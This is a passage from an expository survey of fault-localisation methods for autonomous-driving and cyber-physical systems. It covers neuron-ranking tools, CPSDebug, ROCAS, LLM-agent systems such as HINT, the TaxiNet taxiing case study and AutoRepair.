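That doesn't transfer directly to a controller. A classifier's tests consist of single images with known answers, but there is no known answer for a single acceleration command, and a crash may result from several seconds of commands. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, therefore judge the whole run by its STL specification. Their tool, Tactical, then looks for patterns in each neuron's output over time.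 It can use any of eight patterns, for example:

- The output exceeds a threshold at some moment.
- The output stays above a threshold for half a second.
- The output rises by more than a set amount within a second and a half.

In a failing run, Tactical counts only activity before the violation began, which it can identify by trace diagnosis. For each neuron it then counts the failing runs in which the pattern occurred ($a_f$) or did not ($n_f$), and the passing runs in which it occurred ($a_p$) or did not ($n_p$). One common formula, Tarantula, turns these counts into a suspiciousness score:

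$$\frac{\dfrac{a_f}{a_f+n_f}}{\dfrac{a_f}{a_f+n_f}+\dfrac{a_p}{a_p+n_p}}$$

Suppose there are 40 failing runs and 60 passing ones. A neuron that shows the pattern in 36 of the failures and 15 of the passes scores $0.9/(0.9+0.25)$, or about 0.78, while one that shows it in every run scores 0.5.

To test the ranking, Lyu and colleagues needed networks whose faulty neurons they already knew. They took working controllers for four Simulink systems: a cruise control, an engine's fuel control, a water tank and a steam condenser. They replaced one to three weights with random values and kept the damaged controllers that passed between 10% and 90% of 100 tests. This gave 3,504 faulty controllers. They used 716 to choose settings and the other 2,788 for the main comparison.

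The score was the area under a curve of how many faulty neurons the tool found as its list grew to 20% of the network's neurons. Choosing neurons at random scored about 0.10. The best pattern, a rise in output, averaged 0.21, about twice the random score, and ranged from 0.10 to 0.30 across the 12 combinations of controller and specification. If the area is an average of the detection rates, as the random score suggests, a typical list still missed nearly four in five of the faulty neurons. On one of the two steam-condenser controllers, the best pattern did no better than chance.

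A related tool, *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), ranks individual weights. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the controller's outputs before a violation, then compares failing and passing runs in much the same way. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues report that it found most of the faults in 6,067 damaged controllers. One version gives more importance to decisions close to the violation. This may help when a controller makes one late mistake, but in the car-following run it would emphasize the period when the brakes were already fully on.

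SpectAcle assumes that the controller is to blame for every violation, so it would list suspicious weights even for failures from impossible scenes. Engineers should therefore do the substitution test first and use these tools only on failures that a different controller could have avoided.

### Is a suspicious neuron an explanation?

A high score shows that a neuron's activity correlates with failure, not that it causes failure. Suppose a cruise controller fails mostly when the lead car brakes hard. A neuron that responds correctly to hard braking will be active in most failing runs and few passing ones, so it will get a high score even though it might do more than any other neuron to prevent a crash.

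One way to check is to change the suspicious neurons and rerun the tests. Lyu and colleagues used a search program to adjust all the weights of the neurons Tactical had flagged in 12 of the deliberately damaged controllers and six that had trained badly. The controllers passed between 12% and 89% of their tests before the repair, and all 18 passed every test afterwards.

This shows that changing those neurons was enough to remove the failures. The evidence that the neurons were at fault would be stronger if the team had also let the search adjust the same number of randomly chosen neurons and the failures had remained. The controllers were small, mostly with a few hundred weights, and adjusting almost any sizeable group of neurons might have worked, because changes in one part of a network can compensate for a problem in another, just as a controller can compensate for weak brakes.

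The results for the badly trained controllers matter more in practice, because a badly trained network probably has more wrong with it than one to three weights. But nobody knows which neurons were faulty in those six controllers, or whether it makes sense to single any out. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) searches image classifiers for suspicious pathways instead of single neurons. This fits the way networks compute a little better, though a path through unlabelled neurons is no easier for an engineer to interpret than a single neuron.

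Correctly identifying a faulty neuron, such as "neuron 7 in the third layer", explains very little. A programmer can usually read a faulty line of code and see what is wrong, but nobody wrote the neuron. Its weights came from the training data and the training procedure, which are what an engineer can change. Many fault localisers for deep learning examine training instead. According to *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024), most of them monitor the network while it trains and apply rules to detect abnormal values in measurements such as loss, weights and gradients. HUDD also uses neurons, but it uses their activity to group images that a person can inspect.

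A list of suspicious neurons is more useful to a program than to a person, because a repair program can use it to choose which weights to adjust. *AutoRepair* (2023), among others, addresses automated repair of such controllers.

Lyu and colleagues leave perception networks out of Tactical because engineers can test and debug them in isolation. Isolated testing can find a network's errors, but the emergency-braking results show that it can't identify which of them cause crashes.

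### Driving networks with no detector to replace

The substitution test is easiest when the system has a detector with a well-defined output. An end-to-end network may never produce a list of objects that the simulator could replace with the true one.

An engineer can still replace the entire network with a trusted driver. If that driver avoids the crash, the network could have done better, but the result doesn't show whether it failed to detect the lead car or detected it and braked too late.

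Changing how the scene looks without changing the driving problem may be more informative. In the car-following scene, the simulator could raise the sun or repaint the lead car while keeping every position and speed the same, so the correct driving decisions would not change. If the car then brakes in time, the original failure depended on how the scene looked, which points to perception. Moving the stationary car sideways in front of AlexNet was a test of this kind. If the car still fails to brake in time, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may also have trouble with the new picture.

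The engineer can also try to divide the network. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) separates a vision network into an encoder, which turns an image into an internal representation, and a head, which makes the decision from it. The study attributes about 40% of ordinary misclassifications to the encoder and 60% to the head. For images deliberately altered to fool the network, it attributes about 90% of misclassifications to the encoder. A similar division of a driving network might distinguish a failure to detect an obstacle from a bad decision made after detecting it. But these percentages are for single images with known labels, not closed-loop driving.

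Some end-to-end networks may also output a list of detected objects. If the lead car is missing from the list, the engineer would suspect perception first. Even if the lead car is listed, perception could still be at fault, because the part of the network that chooses the commands may not use the list. To check, the engineer would have to alter the internal values from which the network produces the list and see whether the controlled car brakes differently.

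## Which module or line of code is at fault?

If the car still fails with a perfect detector, and the scene is one that a car could pass, the engineer has to search the rest of the software. In Apollo, an open-source driving system, the prediction module alone has more than 29,000 lines of code. The engineer can repeat the substitution test on other modules, using idealised stand-ins like those in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), but this only identifies the faulty module. Finding the faulty signal, parameter or function takes other methods, many of which were first developed for Simulink models, where engineers build software from blocks connected by signals.

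### Ranking the blocks of a Simulink model

Tactical ranks neurons by how much more often they are active in failing runs than in passing ones, and the same method works on the parts of a Simulink model. *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2019) reports that this spectrum-based ranking is about as accurate on Simulink models as on ordinary software. Its basic form uses only the verdict of each test. A 2018 method by several of the same researchers gets the verdicts from an STL monitor, then applies trace diagnosis to the failing runs to find when the cause of the violation first appeared. Slicing shortens the list further by dropping every block whose output can't reach the signals in the violated formula.

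Suppose a braking controller has one wrong entry in its table of brake forces, the entry for speeds between 15 and 20 m/s. The engineer has 10 failing runs and 40 passing ones, and scores each part of the model with the Tarantula formula. The last two columns count only what happened in the failing runs before the violation began:

| Part of the model | Failing runs that used it | Passing runs that used it | Score | Failing runs that used it before the violation | New score |
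|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-warning chime | 10 | 1 | 0.98 | removed by slicing | – |
| Emergency-braking branch | 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Wrong table entry | 10 | 12 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Main control loop | 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |

The basic ranking puts the faulty entry third. Slicing removes the chime because it has no effect on the gap. The emergency branch drops in the ranking because it mostly ran after the gap fell below 2 m, so it was a reaction to the failure. This leaves the faulty entry first.

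The example makes slicing look a little more useful than it is. In a closed loop, the brakes change the speed, which changes the next sensor reading, so a slice that follows signals through the simulated car will include almost everything that affects its motion. The ranking also comes without an explanation. Bartocci and colleagues object that it doesn't help an engineer decide whether a highly ranked block is faulty, or see how a fault there led to the failure.

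### Learning what passing runs have in common

Their own tool, CPSDebug, looks for the first internal signals that behave abnormally. It learns what is normal from the passing runs:

1. **Record.** The tool logs every internal signal in every test, along with the table entries used and the state-machine transitions taken. An STL monitor sorts the tests into passes and failures.
2. **Thin out.** If two signals rise and fall together almost perfectly (a correlation above 0.99), the tool keeps only one of them.
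3. **Learn.** A program called Daikon looks for conditions that hold at every moment of every passing run. From the pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0), for instance, it can infer that $x + y = 4$. CPSDebug turns each condition $p$ into the STL formula $\mathbf{G}\,p$.
4. **Compare.** The tool checks the failing run against these formulas and notes when each signal first breaks one.
5. **Group.** It clusters the broken formulas by time and marks the blocks they belong to. The result is a series of snapshots of the model, in order.

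The main case study is a system that moves an aircraft's elevators, the hinged surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Whenever the pilot's command rises past a threshold, the elevator's measured position must soon settle close to the command and stay there for a while. The system has spare actuators and sensors, so it can tolerate some faults. In the failing test, one position sensor on the left side failed at 2 s and another at 4 s, and the elevator stopped following the pilot's command after the second failure.

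The tool recorded 361 internal signals and reduced them to 121, from which Daikon learned 96 properties. The failing run violated 17 of these properties, which involved 19 signals in five blocks. The first violations fell into two groups, at about 2 s and 4 s. The first snapshot marks the sensor that failed at 2 s, when the aircraft was still flying normally. Trace diagnosis would have missed this failure because the signals in the specification were still normal.

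Bartocci and colleagues tested four faults in all. The other model was the automatic transmission that many of these studies use:

| System | Fault | Suspicious variables | Origin found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (426 variables) | Two position sensors | 17 | yes |
| Aircraft | Two hydraulic circuits | 44 | yes |
| Transmission (51 variables) | Wrong entry in an engine table | 4 | yes |
| Transmission | Wrong condition for changing gear state | 1 | no |

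The last fault affected only the timing of the state machine's transitions. Daikon's properties each describe a single moment, so a transition at the wrong time violated no property that would have identified the fault. CPSDebug still marked the whole state machine as suspicious, because the signal that violated the specification came from it. Learning the properties took 501 seconds for the aircraft, compared with 654 for the simulations, so the method is practical wherever the simulations are.

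In the aircraft experiments, the passing tests ran on a healthy model and the failing test ran on one with broken parts. Developers usually have a harder comparison to make, because a fault in released code is also present in the passing runs. (The transmission tests all ran on the faulty model.) An unusual value may also come from the test conditions rather than a fault. If the failing run is the first with heavy rain, the rain alone will break some of the learned properties.

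Neither system has a learned component, and adding one would cause a further problem, because Daikon keeps a condition only if every sample satisfies it. If a neural detector lost the lead car for a single frame in one passing run, Daikon would discard the condition that the detector always reports a car ahead. The one-second loss in the car-following failure would then violate no inferred condition. A property such as "the detector never loses the car for more than half a second" would catch the failure, but this is another property about timing.

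### One accident and its near twin

One passing run can be enough to help locate a fault if it is almost the same as the failing run. Most of what happens inside the software should then be the same in both runs, so the first large difference is a good place to look. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to two modular driving systems, Apollo and LAV. LAV is a research system that won a 2021 driving competition in the CARLA simulator.

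In one type of accident, Apollo hits a car that is creeping through a junction. In the example that Feng and colleagues tabulate, the other car moved at 0.98 m/s. Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary, so it expected the car to stay where it was. ROCAS finds this in four steps:

1. **Replay** the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions.
2. **Change the surroundings.** An evolutionary search looks for a small change to the other objects that prevents the accident, preferring objects close to the car and in front of it. Speeding the other car up to 1.2 m/s was enough. This identifies the object that triggered the accident, and also produces the near twin.
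3. **Compare the modules.** The program compares the messages that the modules sent one another in the two runs, and picks the module where the difference began. Here it was the prediction module.
4. **Change the parameters.** In the original scene, the program searches for a small change to that module's settings that prevents the accident. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.50 m/s did so.

The search in the last step also has to keep the car on its original path until shortly before the accident. Otherwise the search could avoid the accident just by setting the car's speed to zero.

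The comparison in the third step treats each message as a tree of fields. Two single values count as 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, and a field with several parts gets the average of its parts. A planning message might contain a lane number and a path of four points. If the lane is the same and one point differs, the difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.125$$

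By this measure, a point that moves by a millimetre counts as much as one that moves by ten metres, so the messages will differ somewhat from the start. The program therefore looks for the first jump in each module's output, compared with the noise in the opening seconds. It then works backwards from the control commands. A jump in one module can explain a jump in the next only if it came at most three seconds earlier. If prediction jumps at 12.0 s, planning at 12.4 s and control at 13.1 s, the program selects prediction.

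Narrowing the search to one module makes the last step practical. Apollo has 1,114 configurable parameters, and each of its four main modules has between 55 and 222. Searching all the modules at once found nothing within 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues collected 144 accidents from earlier studies and sorted them into 12 types. They report a parameter for ten of the types but none for the other two, which account for seven accidents. In one of these two types, another vehicle hit the stationary test car from the side or behind. In the other, the car had no possible route to its destination and wandered off the road. Both systems lacked code for these situations, so changing a parameter could not have helped. The accidents are also less varied than their number suggests, because three of the types make up 116 of the 144.

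ROCAS can only attribute an accident to a parameter, even when a neural network may be at fault. LAV uses a network to estimate the probability that it should brake for a traffic light or a hazard, and brakes if the estimate is above 0.1. In one accident, a red truck at a roundabout pushed the estimate to about 0.2, and the car stopped among the traffic. ROCAS returned the threshold, but the fault could equally lie with the network, for reacting to a truck as it would to a red light. In another accident, LAV braked for a light meant for a different road, and ROCAS found that raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 would have prevented it. A car with that setting would hardly ever brake in response to the network's estimate, even at a light meant for its own road. ROCAS finds a parameter that could have prevented the accident, but an engineer still has to decide whether it was set wrongly.

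### Sorting out whose crash it was

An engineer may want to know whether the tested car was at fault before searching its software. *DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 240 hours of simulation produced 1,109 crashes, all the fault of other vehicles. The paper's tool sorts crashes with a large language model, a neural network that is trained on text and can answer questions in ordinary language.

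They first trained the model further on thousands of American accident reports that identify who was responsible. To make simulated crashes look like these reports, a program describes each crash in a fixed format that lists the road, the weather, the obstacles and what each vehicle did. The model then outputs which vehicle was responsible, the kind of crash, such as a rear-end collision, and an explanation.

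DiaVio's findings on responsibility matched those of two human judges in 93.84% of 211 simulated crashes. Always blaming the other vehicle would have scored about 76%. DiaVio attributed 63 crashes to the tested car and the judges attributed 50, so all 13 errors must have been crashes wrongly attributed to the tested car, which is less harmful than missing its failures. DiaVio took two hours, and the judges took three days.

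Legal responsibility is of limited use for debugging, though. A car with the right of way may still have had plenty of time to brake for someone who failed to yield, and an engineer would want to know why the car didn't. DiaVio also doesn't try to find the faulty module.

### From a failed overtake to a function

HINT, by contrast, tries to trace failures down to the code. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a real Apollo bug that developers fixed in 2017. A car came up behind an almost stationary vehicle and stayed there, even though it had enough room to overtake. Apollo had wrongly predicted that the vehicle would move into the car's path.

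The prediction module contains a function that filters the possible paths of nearby vehicles. Its purpose was to stop Apollo from expecting every vehicle close by to change lanes, which would make the car too timid. The condition amounted to this:

```
if distance to the tested car < limit:
    discard this path
```

The filter discarded lane-keeping paths as well as lane-change paths, so the next steps selected a wrong path from those left. The fix adds a second condition, so that the filter discards a path only if it is a lane change to the left or right. The faulty code runs without an error message, and the visible symptom is a planning decision in a different module.

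HINT works from the recording of one failed simulated run, the map, the design documents and the source code. It never reruns the scene. Most of the work falls to agents, which are programs that give a language model a set task and tools for carrying it out. The first phase looks for the module:

1. A program arranges the outputs of all the modules on one timeline.
2. STL monitors mark the violation interval, the period in which the robustness of the violated requirement stays below zero.
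3. Another program draws the scene from above, with the lanes and the vehicles' paths. A model that can read images turns the drawing and the signals into a written description.
4. An agent lists hypotheses about which module went wrong. It takes the most promising one and runs a prepared check, which specifies what evidence to read. The check asks whether the module's output makes sense given its inputs, the map and what happened next.
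5. The agent decides whether an inconsistency is the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier error, a reaction to one, or a coincidence. It then drops the hypothesis, refines it or accepts it.

In the failed overtake, the error more likely came from prediction than from planning. The planning module kept the car behind the vehicle ahead, which was reasonable if that vehicle was about to get in the way. But the prediction that it would do so doesn't match what the vehicle did.

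The second phase searches that module's code. HINT uses configuration files and the evidence from the run to list, in order, the tasks that were active in this situation, and ignores the rest. For each task, one agent describes what it should do using only the design documents, and other agents describe what it does using only the source code. Both descriptions have the same four fields: the goal, the conditions under which the task acts, the safety limits on its output, and its assumptions about the surroundings. For the overtaking bug, the descriptions should differ in the conditions field, since the filter was meant to act on lane changes but acted on everything.

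The task then gets a suspicion score. Write $V$ for the largest difference in any field, weighted so that safety counts for more, and $N$ for the number of candidate tasks. $R_g$ measures how well the documents support the intended behaviour, and $R_c$ how much of the relevant code the agents managed to read:

$$S = \frac{1}{N} + \left(V - \frac{1}{N}\right) R_g R_c$$

With ten tasks, $V = 0.9$, $R_g = 0.8$ and $R_c = 0.9$, the score is about 0.68. If the documents are poor and $R_g$ is only 0.25, the score falls to 0.28. HINT discards tasks below 0.3, so it would drop this one despite the large mismatch. This avoids sending the engineer after code flagged by guesswork, but it also makes faults in badly documented code easier to miss. HINT then divides the score of each remaining task among its functions, according to how directly each contributes to the mismatch.

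### Seven bugs out of nine

Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 72 faults in Apollo's control, planning and prediction modules. They made 63 themselves, for instance by reversing a condition or removing a safety check. The other nine were real bugs, which they reintroduced by restoring the older version of a function. They kept a case only if the correct software passed the scene and the faulty software failed it. They ran each case at least three times and had two developers confirm from the logs that the fault caused the failure.

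The headline result is a Class@5 of 77.8% on the real bugs. A class is a unit of code that groups related functions and data. Class@5 is the share of bugs for which the faulty class is among the first five on the tool's list. With nine bugs, 77.8% means seven. The corresponding measure for functions, Func@10, looks at the first ten. In this comparison each tool had to start from the failure, without being told the module:

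| | Class@5, injected faults | Class@5, real bugs | Func@10, injected faults | Func@10, real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 66.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 77.8% |
| Claude Code | 28.6% | 55.6% | 25.4% | 55.6% |
| Claude Code with HINT's checks | 55.6% | 44.4% | 63.5% | 55.6% |

Claude Code, a general coding agent, used the same language model as HINT's main agents. On the real bugs, HINT leads by two bugs in Class@5, but seven successes in nine are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 97%. The result on the 63 injected faults is therefore stronger evidence that HINT does better, though artificial faults may be easier or harder than real ones.

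When Zheng and colleagues gave every tool the correct module, HINT's Class@5 on the real bugs rose to eight out of nine. Claude Code stayed at five, and LocAgent and AutoFL, two research tools that use language models to find faults, scored four and three. On the injected faults, Claude Code ranked the right class first 57.2% of the time, compared with 46.0% for HINT. HINT did better when lower-ranked answers also counted, and at finding the right function.

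HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs. It did better than two simpler approaches, one that reconstructs a chain of events from an accident recording and one that attributes the fault to any module whose output breaks a rule. The second approach can easily pick the wrong module, because an error in prediction soon makes the output of planning look wrong too.

HINT did worse when parts of it were removed. Without the written description of the scene, it named the right module for only three of the nine bugs. The other two tests gave HINT the correct module and removed parts of the second phase. Class@5 fell to two bugs out of nine without the list of active tasks, and to three when a single agent read the documents and the code together. Zheng and colleagues say that with a single agent, the model tended to choose functions that merely looked plausible. Changing the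 language model made less difference, with Class@5 at six or seven out of nine for each of the four models tested.

The figures for first place are harder to trust. For the complete system on the real bugs, one table in the paper gives a Class@1 of 44.4% and another gives 22.2%, although their other shared figures match. An engineer will probably have to read several classes before finding the fault.

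The results on public bugs may also be inflated. The fix for the overtaking bug has been online since 2017, and a language model may have been trained on it. This would help Claude Code as much as HINT, and it can't explain the results on the new faults, but both tools might do worse on a company's private code.

The benchmark also excludes faults in perception, the learned part of the car, because Zheng and colleagues would have needed reproducible faults with reliable labels. It assumes one faulty module per failure and covers only failures that appear within five seconds of the faulty behaviour. For a system like Apollo, HINT is therefore a way to search the conventional code around the neural networks.

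### Starting from a vague report

HINT starts with a violated formula and a simulator recording. Engineers may have much less information when a machine already in use fails. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Volvo's driverless mining trucks that starts with a short written report and several gigabytes of recorded data. The report might be only a note that the truck stopped unexpectedly, with a time that is minutes off. There may be no simulation of the scene, so the tool can't change something and rerun it as ROCAS does.

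The system first finds the last normal moment and the first error in the logs. It then builds a timeline of events from the data around those two points, mostly using ordinary programs. Several agents study the timeline separately, each with a different method. One builds a fault tree, which breaks the failure down into combinations of simpler events that could produce it. One looks for reasons the problem happened at this time and place and not at others. One traces the code, and another looks through recent changes to it. For every hypothesis, the agent must give evidence against it or state that it found none. The system then merges similar hypotheses and ranks them higher if several agents reached them independently.

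People who report a failure often add a theory about its cause, and the system shows that theory to only one agent because it can be wrong. In one case, a truck on a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly going too fast and blamed the speed control, which could switch back and forth too readily around its limit. The speed control was fine, and the fault was a similar weakness in a different switch, which turned on the search for undrivable ground only at low speed. When the truck went slightly too fast, it stopped searching for the edge.

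A single agent with the same language model and tools produced three hypotheses, all of which followed the reporter's theory. In the larger system, an agent that hadn't seen the theory found the real fault, but its hypothesis ranked third because no other agent found the fault. Discarding the reporters' theories would also have been a mistake, since in another case only the agent that examined the theory found the correct explanation.

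Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents, using the code as it was just before each fix. Because the code is private and the later history was hidden, the model is much less likely to have known the answers. The system's first three hypotheses included the faulty file in ten cases, compared with eight for the single agent, and the faulty function in six, compared with four. A difference of two cases could be luck, as the team says. The median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent, but both are small compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

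### Plausible causes that are wrong

Language models are good at writing convincing explanations, and a convincing but wrong one may delay an engineer more than having no explanation. An analysis cited by Seegers and colleagues suggests this danger is real. In 48,000 simulated investigations of cloud-computing failures, agents rarely gave up an early theory, even when later evidence contradicted it.

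Both systems have defences against this. HINT's agents must use prepared checks to test each hypothesis against the recording, and the agents that read the code aren't told what the code is supposed to do. The mining system makes its agents look for counter-evidence and check whether their explanation fits the recorded positions and times. Zheng and colleagues' tests of HINT with parts removed suggest that such measures work, at least for finding the right code.

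These defences have gaps. When the documents don't state what a task should do, HINT lets the model infer it, partly from the failure. The model could then invent a requirement that the code happens to violate, and the only protection against this is the lower value of $R_g$. In the mining system, agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between people, because all the agents use the same language model and may make the same mistakes.

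Finding the right code doesn't show that the explanation is right. Two engineers who knew the fixes judged the mining system's hypotheses. In three of the 12 cases, the hypotheses named a file or module that the fix had changed, but both engineers rejected the explanations. The engineers also disagreed a great deal, with one accepting a hypothesis in nine cases and the other in four. HINT's benchmark scores only locations, so naming the correct class for the wrong reason counts as a success. Nobody knows how many of its seven successes were of this kind.

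The checks in HINT and the mining system show that an explanation is consistent with the recording, but several incompatible explanations may fit the same recording. The checks don't change anything and observe the result. ROCAS does, by rerunning the scene with changes, which gives good evidence that the accident depended on what it changed. However, it can change only surroundings and parameters.

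An engineer with a simulator can combine the two approaches. If HINT attributes the failed overtake to the prediction module, the engineer can rerun the scene and give the planner a prediction that the vehicle ahead will stay still. If the car then overtakes, the failure depended on the prediction. If it still waits behind, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. For a mining truck, someone would first have to rebuild the scene. Seegers and colleagues suggest generating it automatically from the timeline of events.

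## Does the explanation lead to a repair that holds?

Engineers can test an explanation by changing the system accordingly and simulating it again. If the failure persists, either the explanation or the change was wrong. If the failure disappears, the explanation may still be wrong, because retraining a neural network can remove a failure for unrelated reasons. Retraining can also cause new failures in scenes the system used to handle.

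### An aircraft that loses the centreline

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, took one system all the way from its first failures to a retrained network. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and a neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into steering. Boeing supplied the network without describing its training images, so the team at Berkeley did not know in advance where it might be weak. (They later trained their own version with Boeing's settings and repeated the experiments, and the figures come from this second round.)

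Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. If $cte$ is the sideways distance from the line, this is $\mathbf{G}(cte \le 1.5)$. To get more varied tests, the team also let the aircraft start up to 8 m away. It then had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m, and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}(cte \le 1.5)$$

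A Scenic program sampled the scenes, and the flight simulator X-Plane ran them. Each scene had six parameters, which were the aircraft's position along the runway, its position across the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start anywhere in the first 2,000 m, pointing up to 30° away from the centreline, at any time between 6:00 and 18:00. The team chose these ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in ten seconds, so no failure was due to an impossible scene.

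Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the second specification in only 55%, and the aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

With so few parameters, the team could look for patterns by plotting the robustness against each one. Three stood out:

| Pattern | Suspected cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent failures in the early morning | Dim light | The plots |
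| Aircraft veers off the runway at about 1,350–1,500 m | A second runway crosses at about 1,450 m and hides the markings | An airport map and the simulated images |
| Erratic steering on clear afternoons | The aircraft's own shadow | A new experiment without shadows |

The third was puzzling because TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky at 8:00, but worse under a clear sky at 14:00. Too much light could not explain this, since TaxiNet did very well at noon. When the team compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under cloud. To test whether it was the cause, they kept the aircraft's position and the clear sky fixed, varied only the time of day, and ran everything with and without X-Plane's shadows. Without shadows, the afternoon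 fluctuations disappeared.

The team also did the substitution test, rerunning the counterexamples with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. All of them passed. The team concluded that the network's errors caused every failure, though, as in the emergency-braking tests, a different response to those errors might also have prevented some. The first experiments included a tyre mark on the runway as another possible cause of failure, but the team removed it because it had so little effect.

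### Retraining TaxiNet

For the first repair, the team set these findings aside and trained a new network on new scenes from the same Scenic program. They took one image from each scene and kept the number of images and the settings the same as before. A second version used a Halton sampler to spread the scenes more evenly. A third used more images from near the intersection and from the start of the runway, where the network also had trouble. Half of its scenes came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, up from a fifth.

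| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the intersection and the start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the more varied images. They also solved the shadow problem, since the retrained network did about equally well all day and under every type of cloud. An engineer who had never noticed the shadow would have got the same result. The repair is therefore weak evidence for the shadow explanation, which rests on the experiment with the shadows switched off.

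The diagnosis guided the third version, with mixed results. The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Over the rest of the runway, the third network did worse than the first two retrained versions. The overall success rate doesn't show this decline. Only a fifth of the test runs start near the intersection, so if success there rose from 35% to 65% while success elsewhere fell from 95% to 91%, for example, the total would still rise from 83% to about 86%. An airport whose aircraft rarely taxi across the intersection might prefer the older network.

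An automated search could also have found where to add images. When the team used cross-entropy sampling to search for failures of the first retrained network, about 79% of the sampled scenes were between 1,400 and 1,600 m and 16% were between 1,200 and 1,400 m.

Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. They did one round of testing, diagnosis and retraining.

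### Training on the counterexamples

Ordinary data augmentation enlarges a training set by altering the images already in it, for instance by cropping or mirroring them. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) proposed adding only new images that the network gets wrong:

1. Generate a scene and render it. The correct answer is known because the program placed the objects itself.
2. Show the image to the network. If the answer is wrong, keep the image and record the scene in an error table.
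3. Use the table to generate more images that are likely to be counterexamples.
4. Add the counterexamples to the training set, retrain, and start again.

The paper used object-detection networks to compare several ways of choosing the counterexamples against classic data augmentation. Dreossi and colleagues, who built the method into VerifAI, describe it as an effective way to improve a model.

It did not work as well on TaxiNet. In an appendix to the full version of their paper, Fremont and colleagues started from the first retrained network and trained it further, each time with 20% more images of a different kind:

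| Extra images | Runs that met the specification |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| From the original Scenic program | 85% |
| From the failure distribution that the sampler had learned | 82% |
| From the intersection only | 73% |

The first row is the network before the extra training. Ordinary new images helped a little, images of likely failures did not help, and images of the intersection made the aircraft fail nine percentage points more often. The paper doesn't explain the increase, but an unbalanced training set seems a likely reason. The intersection images came from a 200 m stretch, a tenth of the runway. After the additions, that stretch supplied about a quarter of all the training images, since $(0.1 + 0.2)/1.2 = 0.25$.

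TaxiNet does fail at the intersection, so the diagnosis is correct despite this result. But the engineer still doesn't know how many images of the intersection to add, or whether adding images is the right remedy. If the markings are invisible, a single image may not contain the information TaxiNet needs, and the aircraft might do better to hold its course for a few seconds. SEDE's retraining, which did beat retraining on random images, drew equally on every cluster of failures instead of concentrating on one.

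### Finding the right command for a controller

Counterexamples for a learned controller don't include correct commands to train on, so *AutoRepair* searches for commands that would have made the failed run succeed, then trains the controller to imitate them.

One of its examples is a car that must stay more than 5 m behind another and brakes too late. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Record.** Run the system many times (10,000 in the experiments) and log the inputs, the machine's state, the controller's commands and the outputs.
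2. **Diagnose.** For each run that violates its STL specification, use trace diagnosis to find when the violation started and ended.
3. **Search for a patch.** Look for a short stretch of replacement commands that starts no later than the violation does and finishes before it ends. Six numbers describe a patch: its start, its end, and four values joined by straight lines. An evolutionary search tries to make the robustness as high as possible while changing the original commands as little as possible.
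4. **Rerun.** The original controller drives until the patch begins, the patch takes over, and the controller then resumes. If the new run breaks the specification later on, go back to the second step.
5. **Collect.** Add the states and commands from the successful run to the training data.
6. **Retrain** the controller.

The patch for the late-braking car makes it brake earlier. The search usually finds several patches, some safer and some closer to the original commands, so the tool needs a rule for choosing one. The paper tests three rules: pick the patch that only just satisfies the specification, the patch most similar to the original commands, or a random patch that works.

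The tests used two neural controllers for each of three Simulink systems: a cruise control, an engine's fuel control and a water tank. The table gives the share of 1,000 new test runs that met the specification:

| Controller | Before repair | Barely satisfying patch | Most similar patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
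| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

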